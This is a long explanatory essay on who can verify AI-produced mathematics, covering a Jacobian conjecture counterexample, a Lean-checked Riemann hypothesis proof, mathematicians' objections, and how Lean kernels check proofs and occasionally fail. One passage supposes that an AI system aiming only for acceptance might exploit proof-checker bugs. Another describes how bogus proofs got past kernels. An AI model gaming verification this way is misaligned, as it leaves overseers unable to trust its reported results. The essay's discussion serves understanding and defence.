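# Checking AI mathematics and relying on it: the gap between those who can verify and those who cannot

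## Who can check AI mathematics and who has to trust it

AI mathematics is mathematical work that artificial intelligence systems produce entirely or mostly. It ranges from homework answers and the calculations behind budgets and building plans to proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for a century or more. Most of it comes from large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so anyone with an account can ask for it. How many people can tell whether the answer is right depends greatly on the question.

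AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics. The research group Epoch AI tests them on FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems, of which Tier 4 is the research-level part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem that no model had solved before, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, describes a newer test of 68 problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Because open problems have no answer key, the test states them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

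Research mathematics shows the same jump. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count famous solutions. There were about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with any stated use of AI. For 2026, Pagel counted thirteen announced solutions, all with AI, including a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry.

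### Using, checking and understanding

A person can use, check or understand a mathematical result. Using it means acting on it, for example by setting a price, sizing a beam or citing a theorem in another proof. Checking it means establishing, by any method, whether the answer or argument is correct. Understanding it means knowing why it is true well enough to explain it, adapt it and notice when it does not apply.

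Checking a result, understanding it and relying on it often happen separately. Engineers use theorems they have never checked. Pagel notes that number theorists spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", which relied on a statement nobody could yet prove. Someone can also check a result completely and still have no idea why it holds. AI has made this common. Pagel describes the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in 2026 as mostly unintelligible to humans, although just under half came with proofs that a computer can check.

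Suppose a shop has cut a price by 20% and now charges 60 dollars. The owner asks a chatbot for the original price and gets 72 dollars, with the explanation that adding 20% undoes a 20% cut. Current models would rarely get something this easy wrong, but the check is the same whatever the source of the mistake. The owner can take 20% off 72 dollars, which is 14.40, and see that this leaves 57.60 instead of 60. An answer of 75 passes, since 20% of 75 is 15, and 75 − 15 = 60. Anyone comfortable with percentages can do this check without using algebra or having an opinion on how the chatbot works.

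Even here, substitution shows only that 75 solves the equation. Somebody still has to know that the equation correctly describes the shop's prices. If the 60 dollars include sales tax and the owner wanted the price before tax, 75 is the wrong figure, and substitution won't reveal the error.

### A counterexample that took AI to find and minutes to check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, is false (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable, one of the company's models.

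The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers as inputs and return equally many outputs, each a polynomial in the inputs (a sum of terms such as 2x or −3x²y). The Jacobian determinant of such a map is an expression computed from its derivatives. Wherever the determinant is not zero, one can undo the map locally, meaning that no two inputs close to that point share an output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original globally. To refute it, one needs a map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output.

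Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, set out the example on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the second is also 0.

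A pupil who is good with fractions can do that part on paper. Checking the determinant takes some university calculus and patience, or a computer algebra system. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*, posted by a teacher, gives short code for this. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. So at least tens of thousands of people could check this result for themselves, though none of them had found the counterexample.

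The search was hard because the determinant of a map like this could have had terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to vanish. The map consists of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes in a post on What's new that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

Most of Tao's post explains why the map works, which the arithmetic above does not show. The explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors. Any one of them can be L, with the other two making up Q, so three different inputs give the same output, and this is where the three points come from. If L and Q have no root in common and their scale is fixed, it remains clear which root belongs to L when the cubic changes slightly,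 so one can still undo the multiplication locally.

The remaining step is to cut the space of pairs (L, Q) down to a three-dimensional slice that polynomial changes of variable turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one type of slice allows this, but admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Evidently, even a leading mathematician may only partly understand a result that nobody doubts.

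### A proof that nobody has read

A counterexample is unusually easy to check, since it is a single object with a property that people can compute. Most famous theorems cover infinitely many cases, and only a proof can establish them.

An informal proof, the kind that journals print, is an argument in ordinary mathematical language, written for human readers. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that such proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes and rely on background that readers share. In principle, a competent reader can still check one alone, without taking anyone's word for anything, but this can take a very long time. In November 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which another expert had been reading for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed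 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models.

A formal proof spells out every definition and inference in a computer language so that a machine can check each step. People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. Lean, the most widely used proof assistant in AI mathematics, appeared in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, which their community reviews.

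Every proof assistant of this type has a kernel, a small core program that accepts or rejects each formal proof. The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of its length or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below any given point and the number that theory predicts.

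The publication consisted of a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no paper. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is likely more Lean code than humans have ever written. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge wrote that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. No human has read the whole proof, and the note is of little help. One expert told Quanta Magazine, for its column *Transformation*, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

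A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the archive without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. One kernel checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

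The theorem is therefore proved, and more people can now rerun the check. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. The original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, whereas the short version builds in one to two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory. Many hobbyists own such a computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels also accepted the short version.

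Understanding has moved much more slowly. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. The argument is hard to understand partly because it spans separate specialties. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the argument, shows that it draws on theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

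Other AI proofs are easier to follow. Human experts have already worked through OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The opacity of the November proof is therefore not inherent to AI mathematics, and it may well be temporary.

### Who can check what

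Pupils can check an answer by substituting it back into the question, if someone has taught them to. The keener ones could also confirm that the three points in the Jacobian example map to the same point, but all of them have to take other people's word on the Riemann hypothesis.

Professionals who use mathematics, such as engineers, accountants and nurses, are in much the same position with research proofs, but they have an advantage in their own fields, just as the shop owner can check the sales tax better than any number theorist. They know roughly how large a dose or a load should be, and they may notice when a correct calculation answers the wrong question.

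Mathematicians working outside their specialty can verify the whole Jacobian example and follow much of Tao's explanation, but for a long informal proof in a distant field they mostly rely on colleagues. Specialists in that field can judge such a proof, given time. However, a number theorist who does not read Lean cannot read 17 million lines of it and has to rely on the software's result.

Only specialists who also read Lean can tell whether the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians intended. There are few of them, and on the Riemann hypothesis they too depend on the kernels to check the whole proof.

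Which of these groups a person belongs to depends on the problem, and writing a paper no longer guarantees understanding it. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI. Hexagon, a new server where mathematicians post papers before review, requires contributors to state how much of their submission they understand.

Some people fear that a lasting and dangerous split is opening between the few who can check AI mathematics and the majority who rely on it without understanding it. Others answer that trust does not require expertise, because anyone can rely on a proof that the kernel of a proof-checking program has accepted. A third group thinks it is normal to depend on what other people know, in mathematics as elsewhere, and expects AI systems to explain their results eventually.

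## The view that a dangerous split is opening

The people who fear such a split are mostly mathematicians and philosophers. They made their case during 2026 in declarations, essays and blog posts. Hardly anyone gives all of it in one place, but put together it goes roughly like this:

1. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without understanding it, so proofs brought understanding along with certainty.
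2. AI separates the two, because it can produce correct proofs that no person understands.
3. Such results pile up faster than people can digest them, that is, turn them into explanations that others can follow, teach and reuse.
4. Society keeps relying on mathematics, and on AI systems that do mathematics, while the group of people who could notice and correct a mistake shrinks.

People outside mathematics come to harm only in the last step, which is also the hardest one to establish.

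### Certainty and understanding

The best-known source for this view is William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Collas (2026) writes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems. He answered that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

In *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), Jun-Yong Park, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, illustrates the difference with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one by one gives 5,050, and anyone who does this carefully can be sure of the answer. Another way is to write the list forwards and then backwards underneath, which makes a hundred pairs that each add up to 101. Twice the sum is therefore 10,100, and the sum is 5,050. Both methods establish the same fact, but the pairing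 also explains it. Someone who has seen the pairing can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 almost at once (500,500), while someone who only did the addition has to start again.

De Toffoli and Duede point out that for most of history, mathematicians had to grasp the key ideas behind a theorem to prove it. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists write in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they fitted into a textbook. Some of these ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses.

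Even failed attempts taught people something. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, partly by looking at the gaps between successive cubes (*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, 2026). The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which increase by 6 each time. This did not prove the theorem, but finding the pattern by himself later helped Gowers understand polynomials much better. The medallists say they often set students problems mainly to develop their skills. A student who gets the solution from a chatbot misses most of that benefit.

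AI has weakened the link between proving and understanding. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), by the art scholar Tanya Klowden and Tao, cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early example. Its solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, passed formal verification but contained many redundant or inexplicable steps. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) points out that even going through such a proof line by line may not reveal why the result holds.

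### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians set out many of these worries in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the main worldwide organisation for mathematics, endorsed it, and 2,616 people had signed it by 19 June. The declaration names five values of mathematical research and argues that AI threatens all of them, often harming students and early-career mathematicians most. It also makes recommendations to individuals, institutions, governments and industry.

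The first value is that proofs give the highest degree of certainty and show why their conclusions are true. The drafters warn that AI produces unreliable or wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. They say this applies to formal proofs too, since mistakes can enter when someone translates an idea into code. They also worry that the pace of AI output is straining peer review. Scientific American reports that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

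The drafters next discuss authorship. Every result has authors who take credit for it and answer for its correctness. The drafters object that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and that companies built many of these models on data taken by exploiting licences or violating copyright.

The third value is that anyone can, in principle, verify an argument independently, without proprietary knowledge or equipment. This gets harder to uphold if the systems that produce the arguments are closed. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, notes that a few private firms now build and study the most capable systems, with limited outside access.

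The other two values are shared standards for judging depth, difficulty and significance, and a community with expert judgment that chooses its own research directions. Michael Harris of Columbia University co-wrote the declaration to protect this autonomy. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), he describes the threat to it and reports a common worry that company publicity, which the media repeat uncritically, gives people a distorted image of what mathematics is for.

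The medallists published their own statement on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that companies racing to solve them as a benchmark could damage mathematics. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao, long an optimist about AI, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed the statement, according to M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

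### Mathematics in two layers

David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, offers an explanation of why undigested results might pile up. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis distinguishes "official math", the deduction of theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuition and mental techniques that mathematicians use to find and understand theorems. The profession rewards official math and mostly ignores secret math. Bessis gained standing by settling a classical conjecture, but considers the definitions that made this possible the better work. They appeared in a preprint that Bessis never submitted to a journal.

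When theorems were difficult to prove without deep understanding, rewarding mathematicians for proving them roughly rewarded understanding too. That no longer works when AI can supply the theorems. Bessis expects formal mathematics to develop in two layers. Mathlib, the library that Lean users review, would hold the intelligible part. "Mathslop" would grow alongside it, as a store of results that people know to be correct through proofs nobody has understood.

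The original archive for the Riemann hypothesis fits this description well, but results can move from one layer to the other. Within days, the proof had a far shorter version and the beginnings of a guide for human readers. Famous theorems will attract this sort of work, but it is less clear who will do it for the hundreds of others.

After leaving academia, Bessis announced a new theorem in a remark on the final slide of one last conference talk and never wrote up the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would. Bessis now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to write up the proof. An AI company that announces results in bulk could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Klowden and Tao likewise warn of a flood of papers that are correct and new but build no intuition in their authors or readers.

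### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede think the meaning of the word "proof" is at stake. In their account, a proof is special because readers can in principle check it for themselves, so they can have a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word. A proof must therefore be intelligible, so that a person can grasp it, and shareable, so that people can pass its ideas on to one another. A formal proof that nobody can read is neither, so those who accept its conclusion are relying on the software and on the people who ran it.

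Someone can accept this whole argument and still be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Duede has even defended this kind of knowledge. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey argue that Appel and Haken gained genuine mathematical knowledge from the computer program they used to prove that four colours are enough for any map, because the program merely automated human forms of reasoning. Language models are too opaque to provide knowledge in this way, but a proof checker that automates human ways of checking can get round the problem.

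De Toffoli and Duede deny that such a certificate does everything mathematicians want from a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson support them in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, holding that a proof can be formally correct and still lack epistemic value (roughly, what it contributes to knowledge), and that it can have such value without being formally correct.

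One problem with requiring proofs to be intelligible is that some human proofs barely are. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, points in Proofs and Prompts to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof took decades and runs to thousands of pages. No one person can fully absorb it. A defender of the requirement could reply that each part had a human author who could explain it, which is not true of the Riemann archive.

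It is also hard to say what intelligibility requires. According to an essay in Boston Review, philosophers describe mathematical understanding as reconstructing the plan of a proof or as having certain abilities to reason, and no two agree. Someone who only needs to use the theorem can probably ignore this dispute.

### Unequal access and lost ability

Klowden and Tao warn of a "digital divide". The strongest AI tools may be available only to well-funded or well-connected research groups, or to people willing to hand over their data and overlook ethical concerns. Even those with access may be locked into one company's model by their institution's contract, although different models are good at different things. Klowden and Tao see some hope in smaller models that people can run themselves and in publicly funded ones.

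Unequal access to AI models matters most for producing mathematics. Checking it can take much less work, as with the short version of the Riemann proof. But people with weaker models may also get worse explanations, which would extend the divide to understanding.

The other danger is that human abilities decline until people are "collectively unable to monitor, control, or even understand" the AI systems they depend on. Klowden and Tao describe this as a risk of one extreme attitude, that thinking is a chore to automate as fast as possible, and they are cautiously optimistic that people can avoid it. They cite chess as a counterexample, since it still thrives decades after computers overtook the best players. However, they wrote when a fully autonomous AI could not yet settle deep conjectures, and the situation they treated as distant has partly arrived.

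Park gives an example of how mathematical knowledge helps people monitor AI. Researchers trained a small neural network on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, then examined its inner workings and found that it converted numbers into rotations around a circle. They could work this out only because they recognised Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves and rotations. Today's leading models are many orders of magnitude larger, and no comparable theory yet exists for them.

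Park also argues that the supply of people with such knowledge is shrinking in the United States. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a 30% reduction. Training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years, so a country that loses this capacity cannot quickly rebuild it.

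AI seems to have caused few of these cuts directly. Park mostly blames budget turmoil, and West Virginia University voted in 2023 to end its graduate programmes in mathematics, when AI could do little research mathematics. Park worries that AI gives administrators another reason to cut, because they may conclude that human comprehension is no longer worth paying for.

### Who is harmed

Much of this case concerns the value of mathematics to mathematicians. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz predicts that computers will soon act like oracles, giving us correct mathematics that we cannot understand. Emily Riehl, another mathematician, replies that such an oracle would not satisfy mathematicians, who want a proof to explain something deep. The lack of such explanations would be a serious loss to them, and perhaps to anyone who enjoys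 mathematics, but it would not endanger the public. The same is largely true of questions about who gets credit for a theorem and how the profession ranks its difficulty.

An engineer can rely on the consequences of a true theorem even if its proof is opaque. Harm occurs only when people rely on a result that is false, or that is true but answers the wrong question, and nobody notices in time. Park argues that serious failures usually come from the second kind of result. After a bridge collapses, investigators need to know what the model left out, and they can't learn that from a valid proof certificate.

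That seems right, but a structural engineer is more likely than a number theorist to spot a missing load. Park's belief that habits of rigour spread from mathematics departments to engineers, physicists and AI researchers is plausible, but Park supports it mainly with analogies. The modular arithmetic example is better evidence, though it concerns the study of AI systems and has little bearing on bridges. So the risk to the public depends more on whether people in each field can still question the answers they get than on whether anyone has read the Riemann proof.

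### A profession defending its status?

Critics suspect that mathematicians are defending their own position. Nguyen observes that AI upsets a system that gives prizes and prestige to whoever solves a hard problem first. Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and notes that technology has made many once-valuable skills obsolete. Finding one's longitude, for example, used to be a great scientific challenge, and now GPS does it for people with no expertise.

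In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares the medallists' complaint to nostalgia for library shelves. When people moved online, they lost the chance discoveries they used to make while looking for a particular book, but Gans has not been in a library for decades.

Some mathematicians concede part of the charge. Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but finds it strange that a profession that rewarded output for decades now blames machines for producing it efficiently. Bessis quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds". Gowers refused to sign the medallists' statement partly because he and many other mathematicians care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken payment from the company, while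 Nguyen works for one of its competitors.

The critics are right that the medallists speak for only one tradition within mathematics. But Thurston was defending that tradition decades before AI could prove anything notable, so it long predates the threat to the medallists' status. Their claim could also be true even if they benefit from it.

The GPS comparison is also weaker than it first appears. Travellers need no expertise because engineers who understand the satellites and clocks keep the system running. Park makes a similar point about automated water treatment plants, which still employ people who know water chemistry because every complex system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee. If mathematics works the same way, most people can safely go without understanding it, as long as enough others do understand it. Neither Park nor the medallists says how many would be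 enough.

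## The view that proof-checking software lets anyone trust a proof

Some people would argue that, at least for trust, almost nobody may need to understand a proof. If a computer can check it, nobody has to understand it to know that it is correct.

Without such software, a reader who cannot follow a proof has to rely on the author's reputation or a specialist's word, and specialists can take a long time to check a proof. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been examining it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. A formal proof doesn't need specialist readers, because anyone can download it, run the checker and get the same result as an expert.

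Emily Riehl made this case in 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She imagines a letter from a stranger in Erode, the Indian city that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan came from, containing either a brilliant proof or nonsense. Checking it line by line would take her hours. If the stranger had written it in a suitable computer language, a proof assistant could check the logic, and she would only have to understand the terms in the theorem's statement.

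Riehl does not trust a chatbot's arguments in the same way, because in Riehl's experience they were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of research. Every model made the same mistake about one technical point in category theory. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the argument doesn't depend on how good they are, because a formal proof that passes the check can be trusted however unreliable its source.

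### How Lean checks a proof

The principle behind proof-checking software is about a hundred years old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Someone who doesn't know what the statements mean can check such a list, and so can a machine. Lean's rules are richer than Hilbert's but just as mechanical.

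Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The theorem is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. `Prop` means that p and q stand for statements, and ∧ means "and". The round brackets contain what the theorem takes as given, including h, a proof of "p and q". The claim is between the last colon and `:=`, and the proof follows. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem to a function in a computer program. This theorem takes a proof of "p and q" and returns a proof of "q and p".

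The check goes like this:

1. Since h proves "p and q", its first part, h.1, proves p, and its second part, h.2, proves q.
2. The angle brackets join h.2 and h.1 in that order, which makes a proof of "q and p".
3. The kernel compares this with the claim, which is also "q and p". They match, so it accepts the theorem.

If the proof were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, it would prove "p and q", so Lean would reject it even though the theorem is true. A rejection therefore shows only that that proof fails.

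Sometimes the kernel has to calculate before it can compare. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 with the proof `rfl`, which establishes that anything equals itself. The kernel works out that 1 + 1 and 2 are the same number and accepts the proof, but the same proof fails for 1 + 1 = 3.

If Lean accepts a proof, the exact statement it checked is guaranteed to follow from Lean's axioms and the definitions the statement uses. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues including Tao, 2026) stresses that acceptance doesn't show whether the statement captures the intended question or whether the result is new.

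### Why a small kernel can check a huge proof

Long proofs consist of many steps like these. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it, and the kernel only has to confirm that it fits where it is used. In August 2026 Claude took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, the proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The kernel needs no more rules to check them than it needs to check `swap`.

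People who use Lean rarely write out every step. They use tactics, which are programs that search for steps or fill in routine ones. Jiang and colleagues explain that tactics don't need to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. For the same reason, an AI system that writes all 13 million lines doesn't need to be trustworthy either.

### Missing steps and extra assumptions

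A user also needs to know that the proof is complete. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not finished. This is useful for planning a long project, but it also lets someone state any theorem, write `sorry` after it and use it to prove others. Lean's editor shows two blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the theorem depends on another one whose proof is missing.

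The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, exposes the gap. It lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. For `swap` there are none. Most advanced mathematics in Lean uses some of three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one.
- `Quot.sound` lets people treat related objects as equal, the way 1 and 13 are the same hour on a clock face.

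If the list includes `sorryAx`, a proof is missing somewhere. Any other name is an extra assumption, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits (September 2026), presents a bogus proof that earned the blue check marks. Lean could evaluate the same operation on a piece of text in two ways, and one returned an empty text while the other returned the whole text. That contradiction can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code without checking them. That option appeared as a fourth entry in the axiom list. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

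The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* turns this into a checklist for anyone who announces a Lean proof. The code should form a project that others can build without errors, the build should include the main theorem, and the proof should depend only on standard axioms. Using the checklist takes some practice with a computer but no knowledge of the mathematics in the proof. However, someone who asks a chatbot to run the check and believes its report is still trusting the chatbot.

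For AI-written proofs, Lean's developers recommend a stricter procedure. They group unreviewed AI output with "malicious" code, which may try to trick the user. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that its statement and definitions match the file exactly, and checks the axioms. With the recommended setting, it also runs the proof through several kernels.

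Most people will never do any of this, but they benefit because so many others can. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations from two editor add-on stores. Any of those users could expose a false claim about a published proof, whatever their standing in mathematics.

### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. A recent case involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, made with the help of AI and without any `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

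The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, which are definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that the bug could also get past comparator. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported it. Lean's developers, in an account quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they had a fix ready an hour later.

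Less than a week earlier they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) says it did not affect people who used comparator. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that earlier bugs came in with features added to make the kernel faster, such as nested inductive types. Machine Logic notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too.

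The Collatz file was a deliberate trick. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a bet, describes it as a cheeky way to launch Kumar's company, which uses a checker with stronger guarantees. Anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could see the trick. The post's author still expects a false proof to survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year, but the other party to the bet disagrees. AI systems are getting good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and a system that aims only to get its proofs accepted might exploit one. However, once developers have repaired a kernel, anyone can run all the old proofs through it again, which is not possible with a human referee who was tired and missed an error.

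Checking a proof with several kernels reduces the risk further, because if they disagree, at least one has a bug. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026, written in languages ranging from C++ and Rust to COBOL. Its tests included 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all of them, while nine other checkers each accepted at least one.

If two kernels each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a given mistake, both would miss it only once in a million. But some of the 36 are variants of one another, and the checker lean4lean is derived from the official kernel, so it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs. Independence also helps less against someone who deliberately combines a bug from each kernel, as Kumar did.

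Even with perfect kernels, a user has to trust the hardware and the axioms. A faulty processor can produce a wrong verdict, but dozens of different computers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. If the axioms contradicted each other, every statement would have a proof. As of January 2026, nobody had formally proved that Lean's logic is sound, meaning that it cannot prove falsehoods, according to POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). Carneiro (2026) proves parts of a kernel correct in *Lean4Lean*, and Lean now comes with two kernels that its manual describes as verified, but the manual still lists the soundness of the logic as an assumption. Mathematicians who trust ordinary proofs make a similar assumption about their axioms, so this is no reason to prefer an informal proof.

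Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, therefore went slightly too far when he promised "absolute assurance" in an interview with The Peterman Post. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), who use AI to prove that cryptographic code is correct, likewise write that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. The Collatz file shows that this is not always true. But a long proof that has passed several up-to-date kernels is probably much less likely to contain a logical error than one that only human referees have checked.

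### Work from unknown contributors

Supporters also hope that checking will open mathematics to more people. A German prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908, drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, according to Anthropic. An unknown amateur with a correct proof would have struggled to stand out among them. If everyone had to submit formal proofs, a computer could reject the wrong ones regardless of who had sent them.

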